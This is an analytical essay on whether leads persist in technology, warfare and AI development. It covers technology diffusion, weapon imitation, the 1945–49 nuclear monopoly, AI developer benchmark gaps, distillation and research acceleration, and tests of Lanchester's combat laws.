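Countries also differ in how widely they use a technology after it arrives. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average adoption lag of 41 years. Once developing economies had the technologies, they used them only about half as intensively as advanced economies did. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been closing the gap in arrival dates but falling further behind in how widely they used the technologies. In their model, these changes account for about 80% of the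 growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

Something similar has happened among firms in rich countries. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, in *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with the rest. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by about 2.8% a year in the leading group and 0.6% in the others. Over 12 years, that difference widened the leaders' advantage by about 30%. However, the firms in the leading group change from year to year, so the figures do not show that any particular firm pulled away.

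The 2019 version of *The best versus the rest* reports that the productivity gap between leading firms and the rest remains after allowing for differences in equipment and markups. The gap is widest in information and communication services, and lagging firms have become slower to catch up. The original study found that the gap in efficiency grew much more in industries where governments had done least to encourage competition, so weak competition may be part of the cause.

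In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates (2023) used a model of leading and following firms to compare possible causes of rising concentration in the United States. Slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers explained more of the changes than any other cause they considered. According to *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), slower diffusion widens the technological gap between leaders and followers, which weakens firms' incentives to innovate.

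Akcigit and Ates inferred the slowdown from how well the model fitted the data, rather than observing it directly. An earlier version of their paper also shows that the firms with the most patents had been obtaining a growing share of new ones, which suggests that they use patents to keep rivals from copying. Those firms could instead have become better at inventing. Still, the result supports the suggestion by Autor and colleagues that rivals have become slower to copy superstar firms.

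### The navy that invented the aircraft carrier

Armed forces can also own a technology and fail to use it well. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and at first it wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own, and this transformed naval warfare.

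According to the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. High costs protect a rich leader by keeping poorer rivals out, but a need to reorganise can hurt the leader most, because its senior officers owe their careers to the old way of fighting. Horowitz (2018) applies the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

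Aircraft carriers are difficult on both counts. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China's navy had worked on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

Price matters less when a technology also has civilian uses, because companies spread it for profit. Countries across Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move armies quickly, and other armies then reorganised to do the same.

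The theory is hard to test, since it may be impossible to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it tries. Horowitz acknowledges this problem for arguments about military culture. Andrea and Mauro Gilli used the spread of suicide bombing among armed groups to dispute the theory. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the two sides disagreed about whether a group's size was a fair test of its ability to adopt the method.

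### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli emphasise an earlier obstacle, the difficulty of building the weapon at all. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that they are now much harder to imitate than a century ago, despite global trade and computer hacking.

Their example of easy imitation is the British battleship Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906. It had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made every existing one obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though the country had little more than a decade of experience building warships and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany managed this partly because its civilian steel and chemical industries could supply excellent armour and explosives. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45%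 of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit their targets.

China had more help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth aircraft. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft, bought Russian fighters and engines, and spent about $22 billion developing its own engines between 2010 and 2015. It began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22 in 2019, with weaker engines and a shape that was easier to detect.

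Advanced weapons are hard to copy partly because so many things can go wrong. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Three slightly loose screws can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. This resembles Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one bad step ruins the product.

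Another reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers acquire it through experience and cannot fully write it down. For this reason, the United States has had trouble reproducing even its own technology. When it needed more of a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process and nearly all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. Restarting production of the F-22 only six years after it had stopped would have cost an estimated $10 billion.

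In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), Andrea Gilli said that engineers and military staff largely agreed with the argument, but that many political scientists objected that a determined state would find a way. Mauro Gilli replied that money and determination cannot replace experience.

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepted that the argument held for the most advanced weapons but doubted that it explained the spread of simpler ones, such as cruise missiles. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis answered that the whole aircraft has to be nearly perfect, not just the parts that hide it from radar. Even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

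That answer doesn't resolve Farley's objection, because a follower may not need to copy the leader's weapons. Gady pointed out that a long-range anti-ship missile costs between a few hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli replied that China was building carriers and fighters too, which suggests it did not think missiles were enough.

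The J-20 has improved since then. Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of one apparently flying with the more powerful engine China had long intended for it. By then the F-22 had been in service for about 20 years, so the Gillis were right that copying it would be slow.

A technical lead can last for decades and still lose much of its military value. China's fighter production, for example, has grown faster than the quality of its engines. 19FortyFive's *Not So Mighty Dragon* reports an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, that China was building about 120 J-20s a year by 2025. At that rate, China would take about 20 months to match the 194 F-22s in the Gillis' cost comparison, though the J-20s' engines may last only a quarter as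 long as Western ones.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency had overestimated how long the American lead would last, judging mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The world learned that an atomic bomb could work when one destroyed Hiroshima. Within a week, the American government published a report on the general methods used to build it. Soviet leaders already knew much more because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, had given them a detailed description of the plutonium design in June 1945. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of that design. Horowitz cites this theft as an example of how rivals acquire technology that has no commercial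 version.

Espionage saved time, but probably not much. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Even with stolen plans, the Soviets needed uranium, which was scarce at first, and reactors to turn it into plutonium. Their first reactor able to make enough plutonium for a bomb started up only in 1948.

The United States did not use its monopoly on atomic bombs to dominate the world, partly because it had very few of them. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into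 western Europe.

Political choices also mattered. After the war, the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million, and its public did not want another war. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union while it had no bomb. In 1946 the American government instead proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though the bombers could not carry atomic bombs.

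It is hard to say how much of this restraint was due to weakness. A government that intended to conquer its rival would have built bombs and bombers faster. Even so, the leader needed several years to turn an invention into a large, usable force, while its rival was catching up.

### Ding on invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's long-run economic power depends more on broadly adopting general-purpose technologies than on inventing them. These technologies, such as electricity and computers, improve work in many industries. Their largest benefits arrive decades after the invention and go mainly to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy.

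Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century and had outstanding scientists. Ding argues that the United States still became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and methods for making interchangeable parts across many industries. It could do so because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan's strength in semiconductors and consumer electronics would let it overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this partly to the wider use of computers in the American economy.

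*Engines of power*, by Ding and Allan Dafoe, extends the idea to war. Russia pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from making full use of electricity in its armed forces. Britain, which had a stronger industry, became a leader in military electrification.

The effect of adoption is hard to isolate because there have been few industrial revolutions, and a country that adopts technology widely usually has good schools and sound finances too. Ding's account does fit the data on poor countries, which now receive technologies sooner but use them less. It also supports Sytsma's decision to model AI's deployment separately from its quality. If Ding is right, a country that invents better AI could lose its advantage to one that uses slightly worse AI in many more workplaces.

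### Would AI speed up copying as much as invention?

As in Davidson's model, a fixed delay would leave followers relatively poorer if AI sped up growth. A country 45 years behind has about 41% of the leader's income per person when the leader grows by 2% a year, but would have less than a thousandth if the leader grew by 20% a year.

AI could make it harder for rivals to learn of an advance. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer engineers would carry secrets to their next employer, although rivals could still steal the software. Military uses of AI are also hard to see. Horowitz observes that a drone flown by software looks the same as one flown by a remote pilot, while rivals can watch an aircraft carrier being built.

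How much AI speeds up copying depends on the kind of work copying requires. Suppose a new product takes its inventor five years of design and five years of physical testing, and a rival needs seven years to copy it. If AI makes design ten times faster but doesn't speed up testing, the inventor can produce a new generation every 5.5 years instead of every ten. The table shows the rival's delay.

| Work needed to copy the product | Neither side has AI | Both sides have AI | Only the leader has AI |
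|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of design, 4 of testing | 7 years | 4.3 years | 7 years |
| 6 years of design, 1 of testing | 7 years | 1.6 years | 7 years |

When copying is mostly testing, AI shortens the rival's delay in years, but it shortens product generations proportionally more, so the delay rises from 70% to 78% of a generation. The delay falls to 29% of a generation when copying is mostly design. If only the leader has AI, each copy arrives a year and a half after the leader has replaced the original. Kokotajlo had this last case in mind, while Davidson expects both sides to have powerful AI.

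Jet engines probably belong in the first row of the table, because the only way to be sure that an engine lasts hundreds of hours is to run it that long. Software is closer to the second row, because a rival with a copy of the program can often test changes within minutes. In 2019, Gilli and Gilli expected AI to complement engineers' intuition without replacing it, but AI systems have become far more capable since. Their evidence about the need for testing will probably hold up better than their view of what AI can do.

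Wide use might remain the slowest step. According to Horowitz, if military AI relies mainly on commercial AI, it should spread quickly, and armies will differ mostly in how well they use it. If the most important systems, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, have no civilian counterpart, he expects that an early leader could keep its advantage for much longer. Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead in artificial general intelligence to make its lead permanent before others caught up.

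AI could also speed up adoption by doing work that people would otherwise have to be retrained to do. A company or army that relied mostly on AI agents could change its methods by updating their software, whereas the Royal Navy had to persuade a generation of battleship officers. A follower could update its agents just as quickly if it had enough chips to run them.

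## Do leads among AI developers widen or shrink?

Rival AI developers often release comparable models within months of one another. New models come out so frequently that outsiders can estimate how far apart the leading companies are and whether the gap is growing.

### Why small budgets might catch up

The most detailed argument that leads will shrink comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. It concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. "Loss" measures how badly the model predicts, so a lower loss is better. For a model that uses its computing power efficiently, they assume

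L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The 1.7 is a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Ten times as much computing power removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and another tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers. One always spends $1,000 on training a model. The other starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Each year, cheaper chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. After t years, the gap between their losses is

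gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Here 0.85 is the initial loss above the floor. The fixed budget's effective computing power grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8), and the growing budget's increases 14-fold a year (3.92 × 3.57).

| Year | Growing budget | Gap in loss | How far behind the fixed budget is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
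| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The gap peaks after ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years. Murray's article for the MIT Sloan business school, *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, gives roughly five years, which doesn't follow from these values. The difference hardly matters, because the gap in year 5 is still within 10% of its maximum. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap would peak after about nine years.

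After the peak, the gap in loss shrinks, but the poorer developer keeps falling further behind in time. In year 10, its model matches the one its rival had in year 5. Customers might not notice such a small difference in loss, but the lead in time is what matters in a race for a patent or a discovery.

In practice, rivals also increase their budgets. By the same formula, a developer whose budget is always a tenth of the leader's would stay about ten months behind.

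The formula also assumes that both developers get every improvement in algorithms. If the richer one made all these improvements and kept them secret, the gap would peak at about 0.55 instead of 0.20, and it would take nearly six years to peak. The argument for convergence therefore depends heavily on ideas spreading.

The evidence in *Meek Models* is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best at any price, and found that scores on a test of general knowledge had quickly converged. Because training budgets are usually secret, they also used model size as a rough substitute. By that measure the gap seemed constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive.

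### When a small difference in loss matters

Gundlach and colleagues name several exceptions to their argument. Two are reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and synthetic data, which is training material written by AI systems. Both can teach a model skills that it would not learn by imitating human text, so the formula may not apply.

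Two models with nearly the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Arithmetic makes up very little of ordinary text, so learning it barely lowers a model's loss but makes the model much more useful. In contests, a player looks for situations that its opponent handles badly. Gundlach and colleagues cite research on board games suggesting that a player with exponentially growing computing power could keep widening its lead over its rival, at least until both approached perfect play.

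They also find that the larger developer keeps its advantage longer on tasks with several steps that must all succeed. This is the same effect as in Kremer's O-ring theory.

Reinforcement learning has already made loss a poor guide to ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, scores still rose by about 6.9 points a year, roughly half as fast as the best downloadable models improved overall. The gap in ability between two developers' models could therefore widen even if their losses stayed nearly equal.

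### Why has OpenAI's loss fallen faster?

OpenAI's loss has recently been falling faster and faster, though it should fall more and more slowly if returns to computing power diminish as the formula says. The company's chief scientist published its record in November 2026 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), while acknowledging that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss, on a fixed set of text that the models had not seen in training. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

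In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

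OpenAI may have been catching up with what was already possible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast decline in loss will end when that backlog runs out.

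Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and there isn't much of it. Ivanov found that measuring loss on code rather than web pages made little difference, but tested other companies' models.

Broader capability scores show no similar break, and METR tentatively suggests this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

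OpenAI's record mainly weakens the assumption that improvement must slow down. It doesn't show whether OpenAI is pulling away from its rivals. Anthropic's loss curve, published in December 2026, also falls over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But companies test on different text and divide it into tokens differently, so the two curves don't show who is ahead.

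### How long the leader stays in front

A better way to compare companies is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it, found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That five-point lead equals about four months of progress at the usual rate. But on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

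Such leads partly reflect when companies happen to release models. Suppose two equally good companies both improve by 14 points a year and each releases a model every four months, with the releases two months apart. The lead then switches between them every two months, and the newest model is always about 2.3 points ahead.

Counting changes of leader can also make the lead look more contested than it was. In Epoch AI's data, the record passed from one company to another five times between September 2024 and June 2026. But Google's two turns in the lead lasted only 16 and 23 days. OpenAI held the record for the other 94% of the period, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 narrowly took the lead on 9 June 2026.

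Anthropic had been catching up for about a year. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scored no higher than a Google model released four months earlier. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was eight weeks behind the best model. These lags are approximate because each score is uncertain by two or three points, or about two months of progress.

Google was also close to the lead in October 2026, when its Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind two models that shared first place (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Which model leads also depends on the kind of work. When GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, it led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

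### The lag of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. For each release, the table shows how much earlier another company's model had reached an equal or higher Epoch AI score.

| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 34 |
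| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 204 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 173 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 140 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 133 |

Open-weight models' lag behind the best proprietary models grew during 2025 and then shrank. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

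These figures may make open-weight models look better or worse than they are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the concerns of its time. On an old test, for example, the leader and the follower may both score close to the maximum, which hides any remaining difference.

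If progress speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind trails by more points, as in Davidson's model. When the leader improves by 14 points a year, a follower four and a half months behind trails by about five points, and at twice that speed it trails by more than ten. Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight models have been improving by 13.3 points a year and the best models of any kind by 16.6, which would widen the gap by about three points a year. If the best models of any kind are instead improving by 14 points a year, as Epoch estimated in September, the gap would hardly widen.

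### Learning from a rival's answers

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers also do this with their own models. Gundlach and colleagues mention that a large model can be used to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run.

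Distillation saves a follower much of the cost of trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may need 100 attempts to find one good solution to a hard problem, and the developer pays for all of them. A rival that buys access to the finished model may get a good solution on the first attempt. It can then train its own model on such solutions without paying for the failed attempts.

A follower that relies entirely on distillation will usually stay behind, because it has to wait for the leader to release a model, collect the model's answers and then train on them. It also needs a reasonably capable model of its own to start from. The leader can make distillation harder by hiding the model's written reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or delaying the release. If the leader uses the model only inside the company, outsiders have no answers to train on.

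The measured lags can't show how much distillation helps followers keep up. A follower could be only four months behind because it trains on the leader's answers, because it reads the same research papers, or because it makes the same discoveries a little later.

### Two refutations of the same hypothesis

A case from October 2026 suggests that rivals can sometimes make the same discovery without copying. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a long-standing conjecture about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the puzzle in the worst cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

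OpenAI published an AI system's refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own that month. According to Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October without human input. The model therefore could not have learned the answer from OpenAI's announcement ten days later, though rumours might have influenced which problem Anthropic chose.

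The two companies were evidently close in at least this kind of mathematics. One coincidence doesn't show that they are as close in other areas, and people are more likely to hear about a near tie than about a problem that one company solved alone. Neither company gained a lasting secret from the discovery. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

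### Does AI already speed up its makers' research?

Both refutations came from models that the public could not use, and public rankings leave such models out. This matters most if a company's private models help it build better ones, because its lead could then grow before outsiders noticed.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

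Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers.

Other, less direct evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Progress may not rise in proportion to code, though, because experiments also need chips and time.

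A commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, which is that the company may have been late to use reinforcement learning on the same scale as OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason before answering, and Anthropic's made a similar jump in late 2025. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability had sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, when AI systems were much less able to help with research.

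If Anthropic's own AI caused the acceleration, a lead might help a developer get further ahead. If Anthropic instead adopted a method that OpenAI used first, the method spread in about a year, and that kind of spread would tend to narrow a lead. The published data fit both explanations. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another commenter redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump in capability, followed by a somewhat steeper rise, also matched Anthropic's models well.

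Even a real research speed-up widens a lead only while rivals lack it. Suppose two companies are level and improving by 14 points a year. One doubles its rate of improvement, and the other does the same a year later. The first company is then 14 points ahead, or six months of progress at the new rate, and the gap stops growing. It would keep growing only if the leader's private models continued to help the leader more than the follower's own or rented models helped the follower.

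### Equal models, unequal numbers of chips

Benchmark scores also don't measure how much work a company can do with its models, so Sytsma treats hardware as a separate gap. A small research group can download an open-weight model that is three months behind the best and do nearly as well on a single task. But a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies, use some of them for research, and test more of their ideas.

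## Do the Lanchester laws turn a small edge into a decisive victory?

Extra chips increase the work a company can do roughly in proportion. In battle, extra fighters can give a more than proportional advantage, because each side's fighters also reduce the other side's numbers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) worked out when this happens in *Aircraft in Warfare*. M. Osipov, a Russian, independently derived similar equations at about the same time.

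### The square law

Suppose two forces, A and B, shoot at each other from a distance. Every fighter can aim at any enemy and picks a new target as soon as the old one falls. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

rate of change of A = −b × B

rate of change of B = −a × A

Here a is the number of enemies that each fighter in A puts out of action per minute, and b is the same for B. Dividing the first equation by the second gives a × A × dA = b × B × dB, and adding up these small changes over the whole battle gives

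a × A² − b × B² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so B reaches zero first. A force's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers.

If 1,000 fighters meet 900 equally good ones and both sides fight to the end, the larger force wins with √(1,000² − 900²) ≈ 436 left. The gap grows from 100 to 436 because the larger force loses fighters more slowly and its survivors keep shooting. Lanchester wrote that when two equal forces fight, "any advantage secured by either side will tend to augment". The gap equation has the same kind of feedback, except that here the leader gets further ahead by destroying the follower.

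A small edge in quality can also be decisive. If both sides have 1,000 fighters and one side is 10% more effective, it wins with about 302 left. With a 1% edge, it wins with about 100 left. But the winner loses most of its fighters in both cases, and a fresh force of 320 ordinary fighters would beat the 302 survivors.

Luck matters too, because the equations describe averages. If every hit depends partly on chance, a rough calculation gives the side with the 10% edge a 97% chance of winning with 1,000 fighters on each side, and a 72% chance with 100. A 1% edge gives only a 58% chance, even with 1,000 on each side.

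### The linear law

Lanchester thought ancient battles worked differently. Men with swords could fight only the enemies in front of them, so extra men had to wait behind the line. Each side's losses depended on how well its opponents fought, and hardly at all on how many of them were waiting.

Artillery that fires blindly into an area leads to the same result for another reason. The more troops there are in the area, the more of them each shell hits, so losses depend on both sides' numbers:

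rate of change of A = −b × A × B

rate of change of B = −a × A × B

Dividing one of these equations by the other and adding up the changes shows that a × A − b × B stays constant. A side's strength is therefore proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The table compares the two laws for fights that last until one side is eliminated.

| Forces | Result under the square law | Result under the linear law |
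|---|---|---|
| 1,000 against 900, equally effective | The 1,000 win with 436 left | The 1,000 win with 100 left |
| 1,000 against 1,000, one side 10% more effective | The better side wins with 302 left | The better side wins with 91 left |
| 1,000 against 1,200 together, equally effective | The 1,200 win with 663 left | The 1,200 win with 200 left |
| 1,000 against two groups of 600, one after the other | The 1,000 win with 529 left | The 1,200 win with 200 left |

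### Why concentration matters more than marksmanship

Under the square law, having only 4.9% more opponents cancels a 10% edge in effectiveness, because 1.049² is about 1.1. Lanchester gave the example of a machine-gunner who does as much damage as 16 riflemen. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 of these gunners, not 63 (1,000 ÷ 16), because each gunner faces the fire that would otherwise be spread over four riflemen. He survives a quarter as long, so he does the work of only four riflemen. If the enemy cannot aim at individuals, each gunner is worth closer to 16 riflemen.

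Better judgement can achieve far more by deciding who fights whom. In the last two rows of the table, 1,000 fighters lose to 1,200 who fight together. With the same weapons and training, if they meet the 1,200 as two separate groups of 600, they beat the first with 800 left and the second with 529 left.

The mathematician Niall MacKay shows in *Lanchester combat models* (2005) that fighting an enemy in N equal parts, one after another, divides its fighting strength by N. Fighting it in two halves is therefore as valuable as doubling the effectiveness of every fighter on one's own side. In MacKay's example, a force outnumbered two to one loses against the whole enemy at once, even though its units are three times as effective. If it fights the two halves separately, it wins with nearly 60% of its units left.

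The commander has to defeat the first group before the second arrives, and a competent opponent will try to prevent this. The opponent can also hide. *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries* (2022) models guerrilla war with a mix of the two laws. Guerrillas can aim at soldiers they see, while the soldiers must fire into an area where guerrillas might be, so the army gets much less out of its better weapons.

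Good weapons can also make up for small numbers when targets are plentiful. MacKay considers a few very effective units facing a crowd so large that most of it cannot use its weapons. The small force finds new targets easily, and at least the early part of the battle is closer to the linear law, under which quality counts as much as numbers.

### Do real battles follow either law?

The best-known evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, a Pacific island that American forces captured from Japan in early 1945. In 1954, J. H. Engel used the law to calculate how many American troops should have remained in action each day, and his results looked very close to the real figures. He estimated that each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American attacker. But the Americans began with about 2.5 times as many troops, which the law squares to a 6.3-fold advantage, and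 they landed 19,000 more within a week.

Engel judged the fit by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, measured it with R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for. The square law scored a nearly perfect 0.994, but the linear law scored 0.90, and many versions between the two also scored above 0.99. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese troops, so each model could be fitted with whatever Japanese losses made it match the American figures. Engel had also estimated the two sides' effectiveness from the battle itself, so the match was not a prediction.

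Iwo Jima also matched Lanchester's assumptions unusually closely. The defenders fought almost to the last man, neither side switched between attack and defence, and the fighting was continuous. Stymfal warns that a model that fits this battle may not fit others.

Researchers have since obtained daily figures for both sides in two much larger battles, the German-Soviet tank battle at Kursk in 1943 and the German attack on the Western Allies in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that no basic version of the laws fitted either battle well or did consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also found that neither the square law nor the linear law fits the whole Ardennes campaign.

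Dinges (2001) found in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* that the equations fit better when troops who were not fighting are left out. Using Kursk data that left out these troops, Thomas Lucas and John Dinges later obtained an R² of 0.62 for the linear law and 0.29 for the square law. When they divided the battle into four phases, every version reached about 0.8. But according to Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) in *Putting the art before the force*, simply assuming that each side's daily losses equaled its average for that phase worked equally well, so the equations added almost nothing.

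Pincombe and colleagues also found that a side's losses at Kursk rose with its own numbers and not with the enemy's. This may be because commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses. From the fourth day on, the amount of German small-arms fire was unrelated to the number of German soldiers. This contradicts a central assumption of Lanchester's equations, that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots.

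The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* lists nine tests since 1975, none of which established the square law for ground combat. The institute adds that Lanchester did not expect the law to apply there, but several examples in his *Aircraft in Warfare* involve armies and riflemen.

Lanchester expected the square law to describe air combat, but Horwood, MacKay and Price found in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* that it did not fit data from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and Korea. In the first half of 1944, for example, the heavily outnumbered German air force destroyed 2,216 Allied aircraft over Germany by day and lost 2,010 of its own.

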